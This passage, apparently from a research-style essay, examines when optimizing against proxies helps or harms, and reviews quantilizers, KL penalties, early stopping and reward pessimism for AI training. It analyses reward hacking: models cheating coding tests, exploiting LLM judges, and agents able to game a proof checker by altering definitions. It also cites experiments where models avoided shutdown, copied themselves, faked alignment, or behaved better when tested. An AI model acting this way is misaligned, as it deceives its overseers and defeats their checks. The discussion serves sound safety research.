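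### What would an observer have to measure?

The theorems suggest several measurements that could show whether more optimization is likely to do harm:

| What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Correlation between proxy and true value under the default | It is zero or negative, so even mild optimization may not help |
| Goods that the proxy omits | They fall as the proxy rises, and losing one completely would be worse than the present |
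| The largest errors in the proxy | They are much larger than a normal distribution would predict |
| True value of the most overrated options | It is lower than that of typical options |
| Value of further gains in what the proxy counts | It is shrinking while other goods decline |

The correlation is the easiest to check, but it predicts only the effect of the first small step. Omitted goods are harder to check for, since people often leave them out because they are difficult to measure. An observer would also need to know whether there are spare resources. In the happiness and beauty example, if the robot began with 3.32 of each, there would be no initial gain and the first step would already do harm.

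Measuring the tail of the proxy's errors requires comparing its scores with careful human judgments. With the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier table, a check of 1,000 random answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that the proxy overrated by more than four standard deviations, compared with 3% for normal errors. But if the proxy wildly overrates only one answer in a million, the same check would almost certainly find none, while an optimizer that searched a million answers would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Checking the highest-scoring answers is therefore more informative than checking random ones.

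The most direct test is to measure the true objective at several levels of pressure, but good results at low pressure don't show what will happen at higher pressure. In the table, heavy-tailed errors gave a slightly better result than normal errors at a threshold of 2 (1.37 versus 1.32), but less than half as much at a threshold of 4.

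## Where does heavy optimization win?

Cases where a simple default beats an optimizer get attention because they are surprising, so a collection of them can't show how often optimization loses. To judge whether defaults win reliably, we also have to look at fields where they don't.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Many problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group, but anyone can check a proposed group by going through its 44,850 pairs.

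Heavy optimization also works well for mathematical proofs written in a formal language that a program such as Lean can check step by step. Passing the check is an almost exact proxy for being correct, which protects the search from the optimizer's curse. Suppose one in a million candidate proofs is correct. A reviewer who accepts one in 10,000 incorrect proofs would approve about 100 of them for every correct one, so the first approved proof would almost certainly be incorrect. With a checker that never accepts an incorrect proof, searching longer only raises the chance of finding a correct one.

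Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. After a German prize for a proof was announced in 1908, people produced 621 wrong proofs in the first year, according to Anthropic. Andrew Wiles published a correct one in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days and which runs to 13 million lines. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, but this wasted only time and computing power.

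The agents followed a known proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Two months later, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a major result, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for computing the determinant of a large table, but according to Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, as Lance Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity. OpenAI released its proof less than four hours after Anthropic's and used a different approach, according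 to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

新智元 points out that a checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what people think it means. An agent could exploit this by changing a definition or assuming the conclusion. For the Fermat proof, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main public library, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

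A search can reach the best possible score on a measure that is a poor proxy for the practical goal. In October 2026, OpenAI found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^2.25, compared with n³ for the ordinary method. A month later it proved that no method using ordinary arithmetic operations can have a lower exponent. But the exponent leaves out constant factors, so the ordinary method could still be faster for matrices of a practical size.

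### Planning routes

Route planning also has a score that a computer can calculate directly. A natural default is to drive to the nearest remaining stop each time. Suppose a driver starts at kilometre 0 of a straight road and has stops at +1, −2, +5 and −10. The nearest-stop rule visits them in that order, for a round trip of 36 km. Visiting both stops on one side before crossing to the other shortens the round trip to 30 km.

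David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch found in *The Traveling Salesman Problem* (1997) that the nearest-stop rule gives routes roughly 25% longer than the best possible on large random maps, while a thorough search method comes within about 2%. In *Certification of an Optimal TSP Tour Through 85,900 Cities* (2009), David Applegate, Robert Bixby and colleagues proved that a route through 85,900 points from a chip-manufacturing task was the shortest possible.

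Delivery companies don't know travel times exactly, so their planners optimize routes using a proxy. The gains can still be large. UPS estimates that its planning system, ORION, saves about 100 million miles of driving a year.

### Learned weather forecasts

The established default in weather forecasting is a computer model based on the physics of the atmosphere. These models are far from simple, but AI models now beat them on most measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds. In forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, its AI system's errors are typically 5–15% smaller than its physical model's (Haiden and Chevallier, *Forecast performance 2025*). The AI system predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. It also works on a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km, so forecasters still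 need the physical model for fine detail (ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*).

Record heat is a harder test because it lies outside the range of past local weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. Each system produced an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that together show how likely different outcomes are. The two middle columns show how much each system improved on the raw physical ensemble three days ahead:

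| System | All temperatures | Whether a heat record would occur | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble with a statistical correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

A fairly simple correction achieved more than half of the best AI model's gain, so comparing that model only with the raw physical ensemble would exaggerate the benefit of heavy optimization. The AI models also depend on the physical system, because their forecasts start from its estimate of the current weather.

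Earlier studies had found that AI models were worse at predicting records, but they mostly tested models that give a single forecast. Developers usually train such models to minimize squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90% chance of 30°C and a 10% chance of 40°C, the best forecast by this measure is 31°C, which doesn't show that 40°C is possible.

The choice of score can reverse which model ranks higher. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared single forecasts from ECMWF's physical model and three AI models. The physical model missed fewer heat records than Aurora, one of the AI models (47% versus 73%), but more of the records it forecast didn't happen (65% versus 29%).

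The physical model generally did better on a score that counted only the occasions when a record occurred. That score ignores false alarms, so a model could do well on it by forecasting extreme heat every day. The AI models generally did better at longer lead times on a score that included false alarms. But that score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a similar miss, which wouldn't suit a city that mainly wants to prevent deaths from heat.

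Weather is well suited to learning from data. Forecasters have decades of global records and find out within days whether a forecast was right, and the atmosphere doesn't react to their predictions.

### Why very large models can escape overfitting

Neural networks can predict well on new data even though they often have more parameters than training examples, which would seem to make overfitting certain. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could fit even random labels perfectly, yet the same kinds of network predicted well on new images when trained with real labels.

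In *double descent*, error on new data falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (2019) that the error peaks around the size at which the model can just fit every training example.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 training cases. Each outcome is a hidden quantity plus noise, and each predictor is the same hidden quantity plus its own noise. The hidden quantity and all the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. A regression chooses the weights that minimize squared error on the training cases. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gradual training would also reach if the weights started at zero. No method can have an average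 squared error below 1 on new cases.

| Number of predictors | Error of the regression on new cases | Error of a plain average of the predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 2.06 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 11.1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | No finite average | 1.01 |
| 200 | about 2.0 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | about 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | about 1.02 | 1.00 |

With 100 predictors, only one set of weights fits all 100 training cases exactly, and it often contains huge positive and negative weights, like the positions in a Markowitz portfolio. With 10,000 predictors, many sets fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise from the training cases over thousands of predictors. On a new case, the resulting small errors mostly cancel out. This regression reproduces every training outcome exactly, including the noise, yet it predicts better than any of the regressions with fewer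 than 100 predictors.

Large size alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a model for overfitting. But a plain average beats the regression in every row except the top one. Equal weights are ideal in this example, so searching for other weights cannot improve the regression. A large model is more useful when no simple rule can express the pattern, as with recognizing objects in photographs.

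In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in real image and translation networks. The peak in test error was highest when some training labels were wrong, and near the peak, more data sometimes made results worse. A researcher who tested only medium-sized networks could wrongly conclude that larger ones would do worse still.

Double descent describes how a model performs on new data from the same source as its training data. It doesn't protect the model from a faulty proxy or from an opponent who seeks out unusual situations.

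### Comparisons that favour one side

Researchers who propose a complex method often compare it with simple methods that they haven't tuned. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural-network recommendation systems and could reproduce only seven. Tuned simple methods often beat six of those, and the seventh didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

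One of the seven was called CMN. To test it, researchers hid one item that each user had chosen and counted how often it appeared among the top five recommendations:

| Method | CiteULike (scientific papers) | Pinterest (images) | Epinions (product reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 18% | 17% | 54% |
| Items similar to the user's earlier choices | 81% | 70% | 38% |
| Random walk between users and items | 82% | 70% | 35% |
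| CMN | 81% | 69% | 42% |

The random walk method goes from a user to an item they chose, then to another user who chose it, and then to one of that user's other items. It recommends the items reached most often, with an adjustment for popularity.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also optimized the simple methods that won, trying 35 settings for each, though these results are often cited as a victory for simple rules. Recommending the most popular items, which needs no such search, did far worse than CMN on two of the three data sets. The study is therefore mostly evidence for light optimization over heavy optimization, and much weaker evidence for no optimization.

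Newer studies have found similar problems. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of an earlier study, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural systems. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) tested five systems that try to infer why a user is browsing, and at least one traditional method beat each of them. The published data for one system had a serious error, with test items also appearing in the training data for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

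Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) found something similar for recommenders based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, they report that simpler methods, when tuned, consistently beat the results in the original papers.

Poor tuning can also make a complex method look worse than it is. When Shehzad and colleagues ran the published code for a system called DGCF on one data set, DGCF found 13.3% of the relevant items, compared with 18.3% for the random walk. With settings that other researchers had found by systematic tuning, DGCF found 17.3%. The random walk still did better, but bad settings had caused most of the original gap. The single-forecast tests of AI weather models were unfair in a similar way, since they penalized the models for giving averages.

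More complex recommenders sometimes win. *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that systems based on large language models beat conventional ones on five data sets covering fashion, news, video, books and music. When predicting a user's next choice, they improved ranking quality by up to 170%. But the language models were too slow for real-time recommendations, so a company that needs instant answers might still choose the simpler system.

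### What separates wins from losses

Five conditions help explain these results: how accurate the proxy is, how much data there is for each choice the optimizer makes, whether the patterns last, whether opponents respond, and how much harm a bad outcome does. An asterisk marks a judgment that doesn't rest directly on a measurement or on how the task works.

| Case | Result of heavy optimization | Accuracy of proxy | Data per choice | Stability | Opponents | Cost of a bad outcome |
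|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proofs | Wins | Nearly exact | None needed | Complete | None | Low* |
| Delivery routes | Wins | High with good maps* | Little needed* | High* | None | Low* |
| Weather several days ahead | Wins on most measures | High, but depends on the score for extremes | Plentiful* | High* | None | High for missed extremes* |
| Walmart sales in the M5 contest | Best entries win | High* | Plentiful* | Fairly high* | Few* | Low* |
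| Product recommendations | Often loses to tuned simple methods | Moderate* | Little for many users* | Moderate* | Some sellers* | Low* |
| Markowitz portfolio of 25 shares | Usually loses to an equal split | Low | Very little | Low* | Other investors* | Moderate* |
| KataGo against an opponent trained to beat it | Loses where amateurs win | Low in rare positions | Little for those positions | Low | Yes | Low* |
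| Language model trained hard against a reward model | Can fall below the base policy | Falls for unusual answers | Little for unusual answers | Low* | None needed | Depends on use* |

Favourable conditions tend to occur together in the table, so these eight hand-picked cases can't show which matters most. They do show that a large amount of data isn't enough, since KataGo lost despite training on a vast number of games. A large data set isn't always necessary either, because a proof checker or a good map can score a new option directly, without inferring its value from past cases.

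The larger the loss from a bad outcome, the more often an optimizer has to succeed to beat the default. Suppose it gains 1 unit over the default in 99 uses out of 100 and loses 200 units in the other. On average, it does about 1 unit worse than the default per use. If the user can recognize the bad result before using it and keep the default instead, the average becomes a gain of 0.99 units. Proof checkers allow this by rejecting a failed proof before anyone relies on it, whereas an investor usually learns that a portfolio was bad only after losing the money.

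## How can optimization pressure in AI systems be limited, and at what cost?

An investor who bans short selling and a developer who adds a KL penalty both accept a lower proxy score to stay closer to the default. Researchers have proposed several such limits for AI systems. They offer different guarantees, and some reduce useful performance much more than others.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a limit called a *quantilizer*. It picks at random from the top fraction q, by proxy score, of the actions that some base distribution would produce, rather than taking the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a base distribution that gives each action the probability that a person would take it. An AI system told to make money on the stock market might then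 find better trades than most people do, but would be unlikely to cause a crash for profit, because people hardly ever try that.

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer could work as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 actions from the base distribution.
2. Rank them by proxy score.
3. Keep the top 1%, which is 100 actions.
4. Pick one of the 100 at random.

With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer comes closer to maximizing the proxy over everything the base distribution could produce.

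A short proof shows that the harm a quantilizer can do is limited. Let p(a) be the base probability of an action a, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from a that the proxy leaves out.

1. The actions in the top fraction have base probabilities that add up to q. The quantilizer divides these by q so that they add up to 1, and gives every other action a probability of zero.
2. No action therefore has a probability above p(a)/q.
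3. Multiplying by the costs and adding up gives

expected cost ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a disastrous action at most once in 10,000 choices. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. A maximizer would pick a disastrous action every time if that action had the highest score.

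The proof of the quantilizer's 1/q limit doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful. Best-of-n sampling similarly limits expected harm to n times the base level, because it can return an answer only if that answer appears among the n samples. But Taylor proved that no method with the 1/q limit has a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer.

In Gans's three-answer example, where the proxy slightly overrates a rare bad answer, a quantilizer gives these results:

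| q | Chance of the rare bad answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The quantilizer's best result, 0.880, is higher than best-of-n's peak of 0.844. With q = 0.51, the quantilizer never gives the mediocre second answer, and it only doubles the chance of the bad one. But when q is below about 0.064, it does worse than the base policy. The proof limits how much harm a quantilizer adds, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

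### Tests on three simulated tasks

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. The base distribution was a set of recordings of people doing each task. Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy scores.

| Task | Recordings | True objective | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
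| Drive a car out of a valley | 901 | Finish quickly | How far right the car is |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | 3,835 | Stay up and move forward | How far the robot leans forward |
| Play video pinball | 380 | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Points |

Reinforcement learning on the proxy failed in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better in each. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers.

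The quantilizers did less well against the default of imitating all the recordings. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Estimation error may be one reason, because a smaller q leaves fewer recordings to learn from. For example, the top eighth of the pinball recordings is about 48 games.

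Pinball was also the only task in which the quantilizer had a theoretical guarantee. The guarantee assumes that an action's true value can be far below its proxy score but not far above it. Carey proved that without this assumption, quantilizing is no longer the safest choice. If the true value can exceed the proxy score by any amount but fall below it only by a limited amount, either plain imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee. If the gap can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

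Hidden gains are a problem because they can mask hidden losses in the average. Suppose one base action in a thousand brings a hidden gain of 1,000 units and another brings a hidden loss of 1,000, so the base distribution breaks even. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might keep the harmful action and drop the helpful one, losing 10 units on average. *When to use quantilization* describes this as a realistic problem for fully autonomous systems, whose ordinary actions can have large and unforeseen effects. It is more optimistic about tasks in which doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

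### Objections to quantilizers

A quantilizer's safety and usefulness both depend on its base distribution. If 1% of base actions are disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a disaster every time, because it can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If the base distribution consists of random movements, even the best 1% may be useless.

A language model trained to imitate people can be a flawed base distribution because it can behave in ways that no person would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studied reinforcement learning that uses a KL penalty to stay close to such an imitator. The training tended to amplify simple behaviours that the imitator could produce, even when they didn't resemble what the people it learned from would do. The paper proves that a more pessimistic kind of imitator could avoid the problem, as long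 as the people it imitates never attempt the dangerous action themselves, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build one.

Quantilizers are also less safe when they make repeated choices. Suppose an agent makes twenty choices, each between two options that are equally likely under the base distribution, and only one sequence of choices leads to disaster. The base distribution produces that sequence about once in a million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes the higher-scoring option at every step. If the proxy gives the higher score to the disastrous sequence's option each time, disaster is certain, even though each step only doubles the probability of the chosen option.

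One reply is to quantilize whole plans. With q = 0.5 for the complete sequence, the risk would be at most two in a million. But the agent would then have to compare complete plans, which takes a lot of computation for long tasks, and it would need a way to handle surprises. Another reply is that the 1/q limit still holds for separate choices if the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend the method to long series of decisions. It gives an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, but the assumption excludes the twenty-step example.

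An agent might also get around its own limit by building or hiring a maximizer. MIRI replies that the limit applies to this action too. If an action drawn from the base distribution would almost never hand control to a maximizer, the quantilizer's action does so with at most 1/q times that probability.

The most serious objection to limiting optimization is that it reduces performance, because the limit applies to rare successes as well as rare disasters. If one candidate proof in a million is correct, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces a correct proof at most once in 10,000 attempts on average, while a maximizer with a reliable proof checker would find one every time.

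### Choosing q from the proxy's reliability

Developers could reduce this loss by choosing q according to how reliable the proxy is. *Another view of quantilizers* shows why this makes sense. Suppose the proxy overrates the base distribution's actions by at most k on average, and nothing else is known about its errors. In the worst case, the best policy is then a quantilizer, or doing nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a positive result. If the true value is never above the proxy score, then

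average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/q

The table applies this to proxy scores that are normally distributed under the base distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true value if k = 0.1 | Guaranteed true value if k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
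| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | −1.66 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −7.33 | 1.67 |

The best guarantee comes from a q of about 0.2 with the less reliable proxy and about 0.025 with the more reliable one, so the optimizer can safely be much more selective with the second.

To measure k, developers could draw new actions from the base distribution and compare their proxy scores with careful human judgments. This works for common errors but can miss rare, enormous ones. If the proxy overrates one action in a million by 100,000 units, that action alone makes k equal to 0.1, and a check of 1,000 actions has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Developers would also be tempted to keep lowering q in small steps, since each step improves measured performance and adds little risk.

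### KL penalties

Most developers who train language models with human preferences limit optimization with a KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that, in practice, the model often receives the reward-model score at the end of its answer and a penalty at every token for choosing words that were less likely under the base policy.

The KL penalty limits how far a model moves on average, which is a weaker restriction than a quantilizer's. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 from its base distribution and takes a one-in-a-million action at most once in 10,000 times. Another policy with the same KL divergence could take that action 38% of the time, and a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.1 could take it about 1.2% of the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction.

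Training with a KL penalty can still make cheating much more common if the grader accepts both honest work and cheating. Suppose a model solves a coding task correctly 1% of the time, cheats its way past the tests 0.1% of the time and otherwise fails. The grader gives both kinds of success the same reward, so ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. As the pass rate approaches 100%, the share of correct answers approaches about 91% and the share of cheating about 9%. Cheating is then about ninety times as common as before, even though the ratio of honest work to cheating is unchanged.

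KL penalties can help with estimation error because they keep the model near answers for which the reward model has more data. Aouad and colleagues rely on this in their rule for matching the KL limit to the number of comparisons. But the penalty doesn't help much if bad answers with high scores lie close to the base policy.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a judge based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it without a penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, then used a stronger model to assess the results. All the trained models exploited the judge to a similar degree. OpenAI's earlier experiments on overoptimization also found no measurable benefit from the penalty.

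A KL penalty also slows training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, and warns that dropping it with reward models or AI judges risks reward hacking. The paper proposes steering training away from policies whose proxy score changes sharply when the policy changes slightly, because it found that such policies are often exploiting the proxy. In its tests, this method successfully replaced the KL penalty. But the theoretical argument for the method assumes, among other things, that true quality changes smoothly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that this may not hold when a grader only accepts or rejects answers.

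### Early stopping

Developers can also stop training before performance on the true objective falls. If they can measure that performance, they only need to check it regularly. In the legal-question experiment, accuracy on a separate set of questions began to fall early in training, so someone watching it could have stopped the run.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to tell when to stop optimizing without measuring the true objective. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. Each policy is then a point in a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and moving further in that direction earns more reward.

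The proxy and the true objective are two such directions. Training that starts inside the solid first moves straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true objective if the angle between the two is less than 90°. When training reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue in that direction, so it slides along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, and this may lower the true objective. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true objective becomes more likely to fall as training goes on.

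Suppose the developers know that the angle is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop when the path has turned so far that it would lower at least one possible true objective within that angle. This happens when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain at the start

The less accurate the proxy (the larger θ is), the earlier training must stop. If θ is 10°, training can continue until the rate of gain has fallen to 17% of its starting value. It must stop at 50% if θ is 30°, and at 87% if θ is 60°.

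Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly chosen true objectives and proxies. Without early stopping, the true objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the type and size of the world. They recommend the method mainly when avoiding a fall matters more than good performance.

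The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the real angle is larger, the true objective may fall as far as it would without the rule. Commenters on a post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, make the more basic objection that the angle treats every situation and action as equally important, while a proxy usually fails because it is accurate in familiar situations and badly wrong in new ones. Such a proxy could have a large angle even though it looks excellent in ordinary tests. One of the researchers agrees that the angle often won't match people's impression of how close two goals are, and thinks the result is most useful where developers can estimate the angle during training.

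Another commenter worries that the rule would stop training too soon to be useful. If a game character gets points for moving right, early training also makes it more likely to fall into a pit. A rule that protects every possible goal, including falling into pits, would stop training before the character learned to jump over them. A reply points out that a small enough angle excludes such perverse goals, but the developers would still have to show that the angle is small.

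### Pessimistic rewards

Instead of restricting the whole policy, developers can lower the scores of individual answers that the reward model is unlikely to judge well. This resembles shrinkage, and also the cautious form of offline reinforcement learning that lowers its estimates for rarely seen actions. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied the idea to best-of-n sampling:

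1. Take the reward model's internal representation of each answer in a set of typical answers.
2. Train a small network to predict these representations.
3. For each new answer, measure how far the network's prediction is from the real representation. A large error suggests that the answer is unusual.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the answer's reward, and choose the answer with the highest result.

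They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to generate up to 512 answers to each question. They trained the small network only on answers to school mathematics problems, then tested the method on those problems and on two harder sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Measured at | Reward model only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Best n | 79.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
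| | n = 512 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Best n | 11.5 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| | n = 512 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | Best n | 17.3 | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| | n = 512 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With 512 answers, the penalty improved on the reward model alone in all three tests. But on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical-looking answer worked best. The reward model was so unreliable on those tests that using even a reduced version of its score made the results worse.

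Part of the gain may come from formatting. On one question, the reward model gave first place to a long, wrong answer that didn't end in the required form, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required form from near the bottom to first place. The main results also come from only one language model and one reward model.

Yu and colleagues argue that limits on the whole distribution of answers are too conservative because they discourage all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Their own penalty can also discourage good answers, since an original answer may look unfamiliar, and it fails to detect bad answers that look ordinary. In their tests, a larger prediction network did slightly worse, apparently because it also predicted the representations of unusual answers well.

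These limits mainly address errors in the proxy. They help less when people adapt to the system, because their reactions can change how much harm an action does. A quantilizer that rarely did harm during testing might do so more often once opponents learn which situations lead it to make mistakes. Developers would then have to measure the risk again under attack, as researchers did with KataGo.

### Is a general cap necessary?

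*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers need a cap on how far they optimize general-purpose AI systems, whatever the task. The argument by Maier and colleagues has five steps:

1. Training never fully achieves the objective that developers give it, because models, data and computing power are limited.
2. That objective is itself only a proxy, since nobody can write down everything people want.
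3. Under strong optimization, such gaps can make the true result worse. Whether they do depends on how common extreme errors are, which nobody can determine in advance for a goal as complicated as human preferences.
4. Capable agents tend to gain resources and resist correction, because this helps with almost any goal. Passing the breaking point could therefore mean losing control permanently.
5. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, a limit is necessary.

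Developers could limit optimization pressure by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting the model's size so that it can't optimize any further.

When the breaking point is uncertain, whether developers should stop optimizing depends on whether people can notice a failure and recover from it. Suppose each increase in optimization has a 2% chance of passing the breaking point and otherwise adds 1 unit of value. If developers can detect the failure and undo it with a loss of 10 units, each increase gains about 0.78 units on average, so they should continue. If the failure is permanent and the loss is 1,000 units, each increase loses about 19 units on average, so they should stop.

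The case for a cap therefore rests mostly on the fourth step. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere, avoided shutdown or pretended to share their developers' aims. These experiments are reasons to take the risk seriously, but they don't show how likely a permanent loss of control is. Maier and colleagues also acknowledge that some philosophers dispute the claim that capable agents must seek power or resist correction.

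The third step is also uncertain. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" because a general-purpose system can depart from what people want in so many ways. The mathematical results they rely on cover particular probability distributions, and the evidence on real reward models is mixed. Kwa and colleagues found few signs of extreme errors in two of them, but quality eventually fell in OpenAI's experiments.

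Even if a cap is necessary, the argument for it doesn't determine where to set it. If nobody can locate the breaking point, it might lie below the cap, which would then give no protection, or so far above it that the cap would prevent years of useful progress. Developers can't set a safety margin without some estimate of the breaking point. They could raise the limit in small steps and test the system at each one, but that works only if the tests detect trouble in time and the system doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test.

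It is also unclear what the cap should limit. KL divergence, training time, model size and the number of sampled answers are all forms of optimization pressure, and a limit on one may lead developers to increase another. Smaller models aren't always safer, since the larger network in the CoinRun experiments usually did at least as well on new levels. Restricting a model's size or stopping its training early also makes it worse at the objective it was given, which widens two of the gaps in the first step.

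### What a cap would cost

A strict cap on all optimization would give up the most value where the proxy is nearly exact. For example, searching longer for a computer-checked proof can waste computing power, but it doesn't make a false proof pass. The cap would still restrict such searches as much as it restricts training against an unreliable judge. Setting limits by task could avoid this, although the skills a model gains from checkable tasks may also make it more capable at others.

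Competition makes a voluntary cap on optimization hard to maintain. Suppose two developers each earn 10 units if both respect the cap. If only one exceeds it, that developer earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both exceed it, each earns 8. Each developer earns more by exceeding the cap whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither did. A cap that only one developer follows could increase the overall risk if customers move to the less careful developer. A binding rule for all developers would change these incentives, but regulators would need a limit they could check from outside. Training compute is easier to verify than KL divergence, but it is a worse measure of how hard a model has exploited its proxy.

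Developers could instead improve the proxy. In the earlier table, reducing the average error from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the best value that any choice of q could guarantee from 0.90 to 1.94. The low cheating rates of some recent models suggest that better graders and training can also reduce harm without reducing optimization. Maier and colleagues would reply that every improved proxy still leaves something out, and that developers will use the improvement to justify more optimization. More data alone helps only slowly, according to Aouad and colleagues' formula. A better proxy is therefore a reason to loosen a limit on optimization, but not to remove it where failure would be permanent.

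### Do the finance and medicine cases support a cap?

The portfolio results support limits on optimization that depend on how much data is available. With ten years of returns, the Markowitz method often did worse than an equal split, but with about forty years it did better on several data sets. One of the most successful models in DeMiguel and colleagues' draft was an optimizer constrained to stay near the equal split. A fixed cap on optimization for every investor would have ruled out some of the best results.

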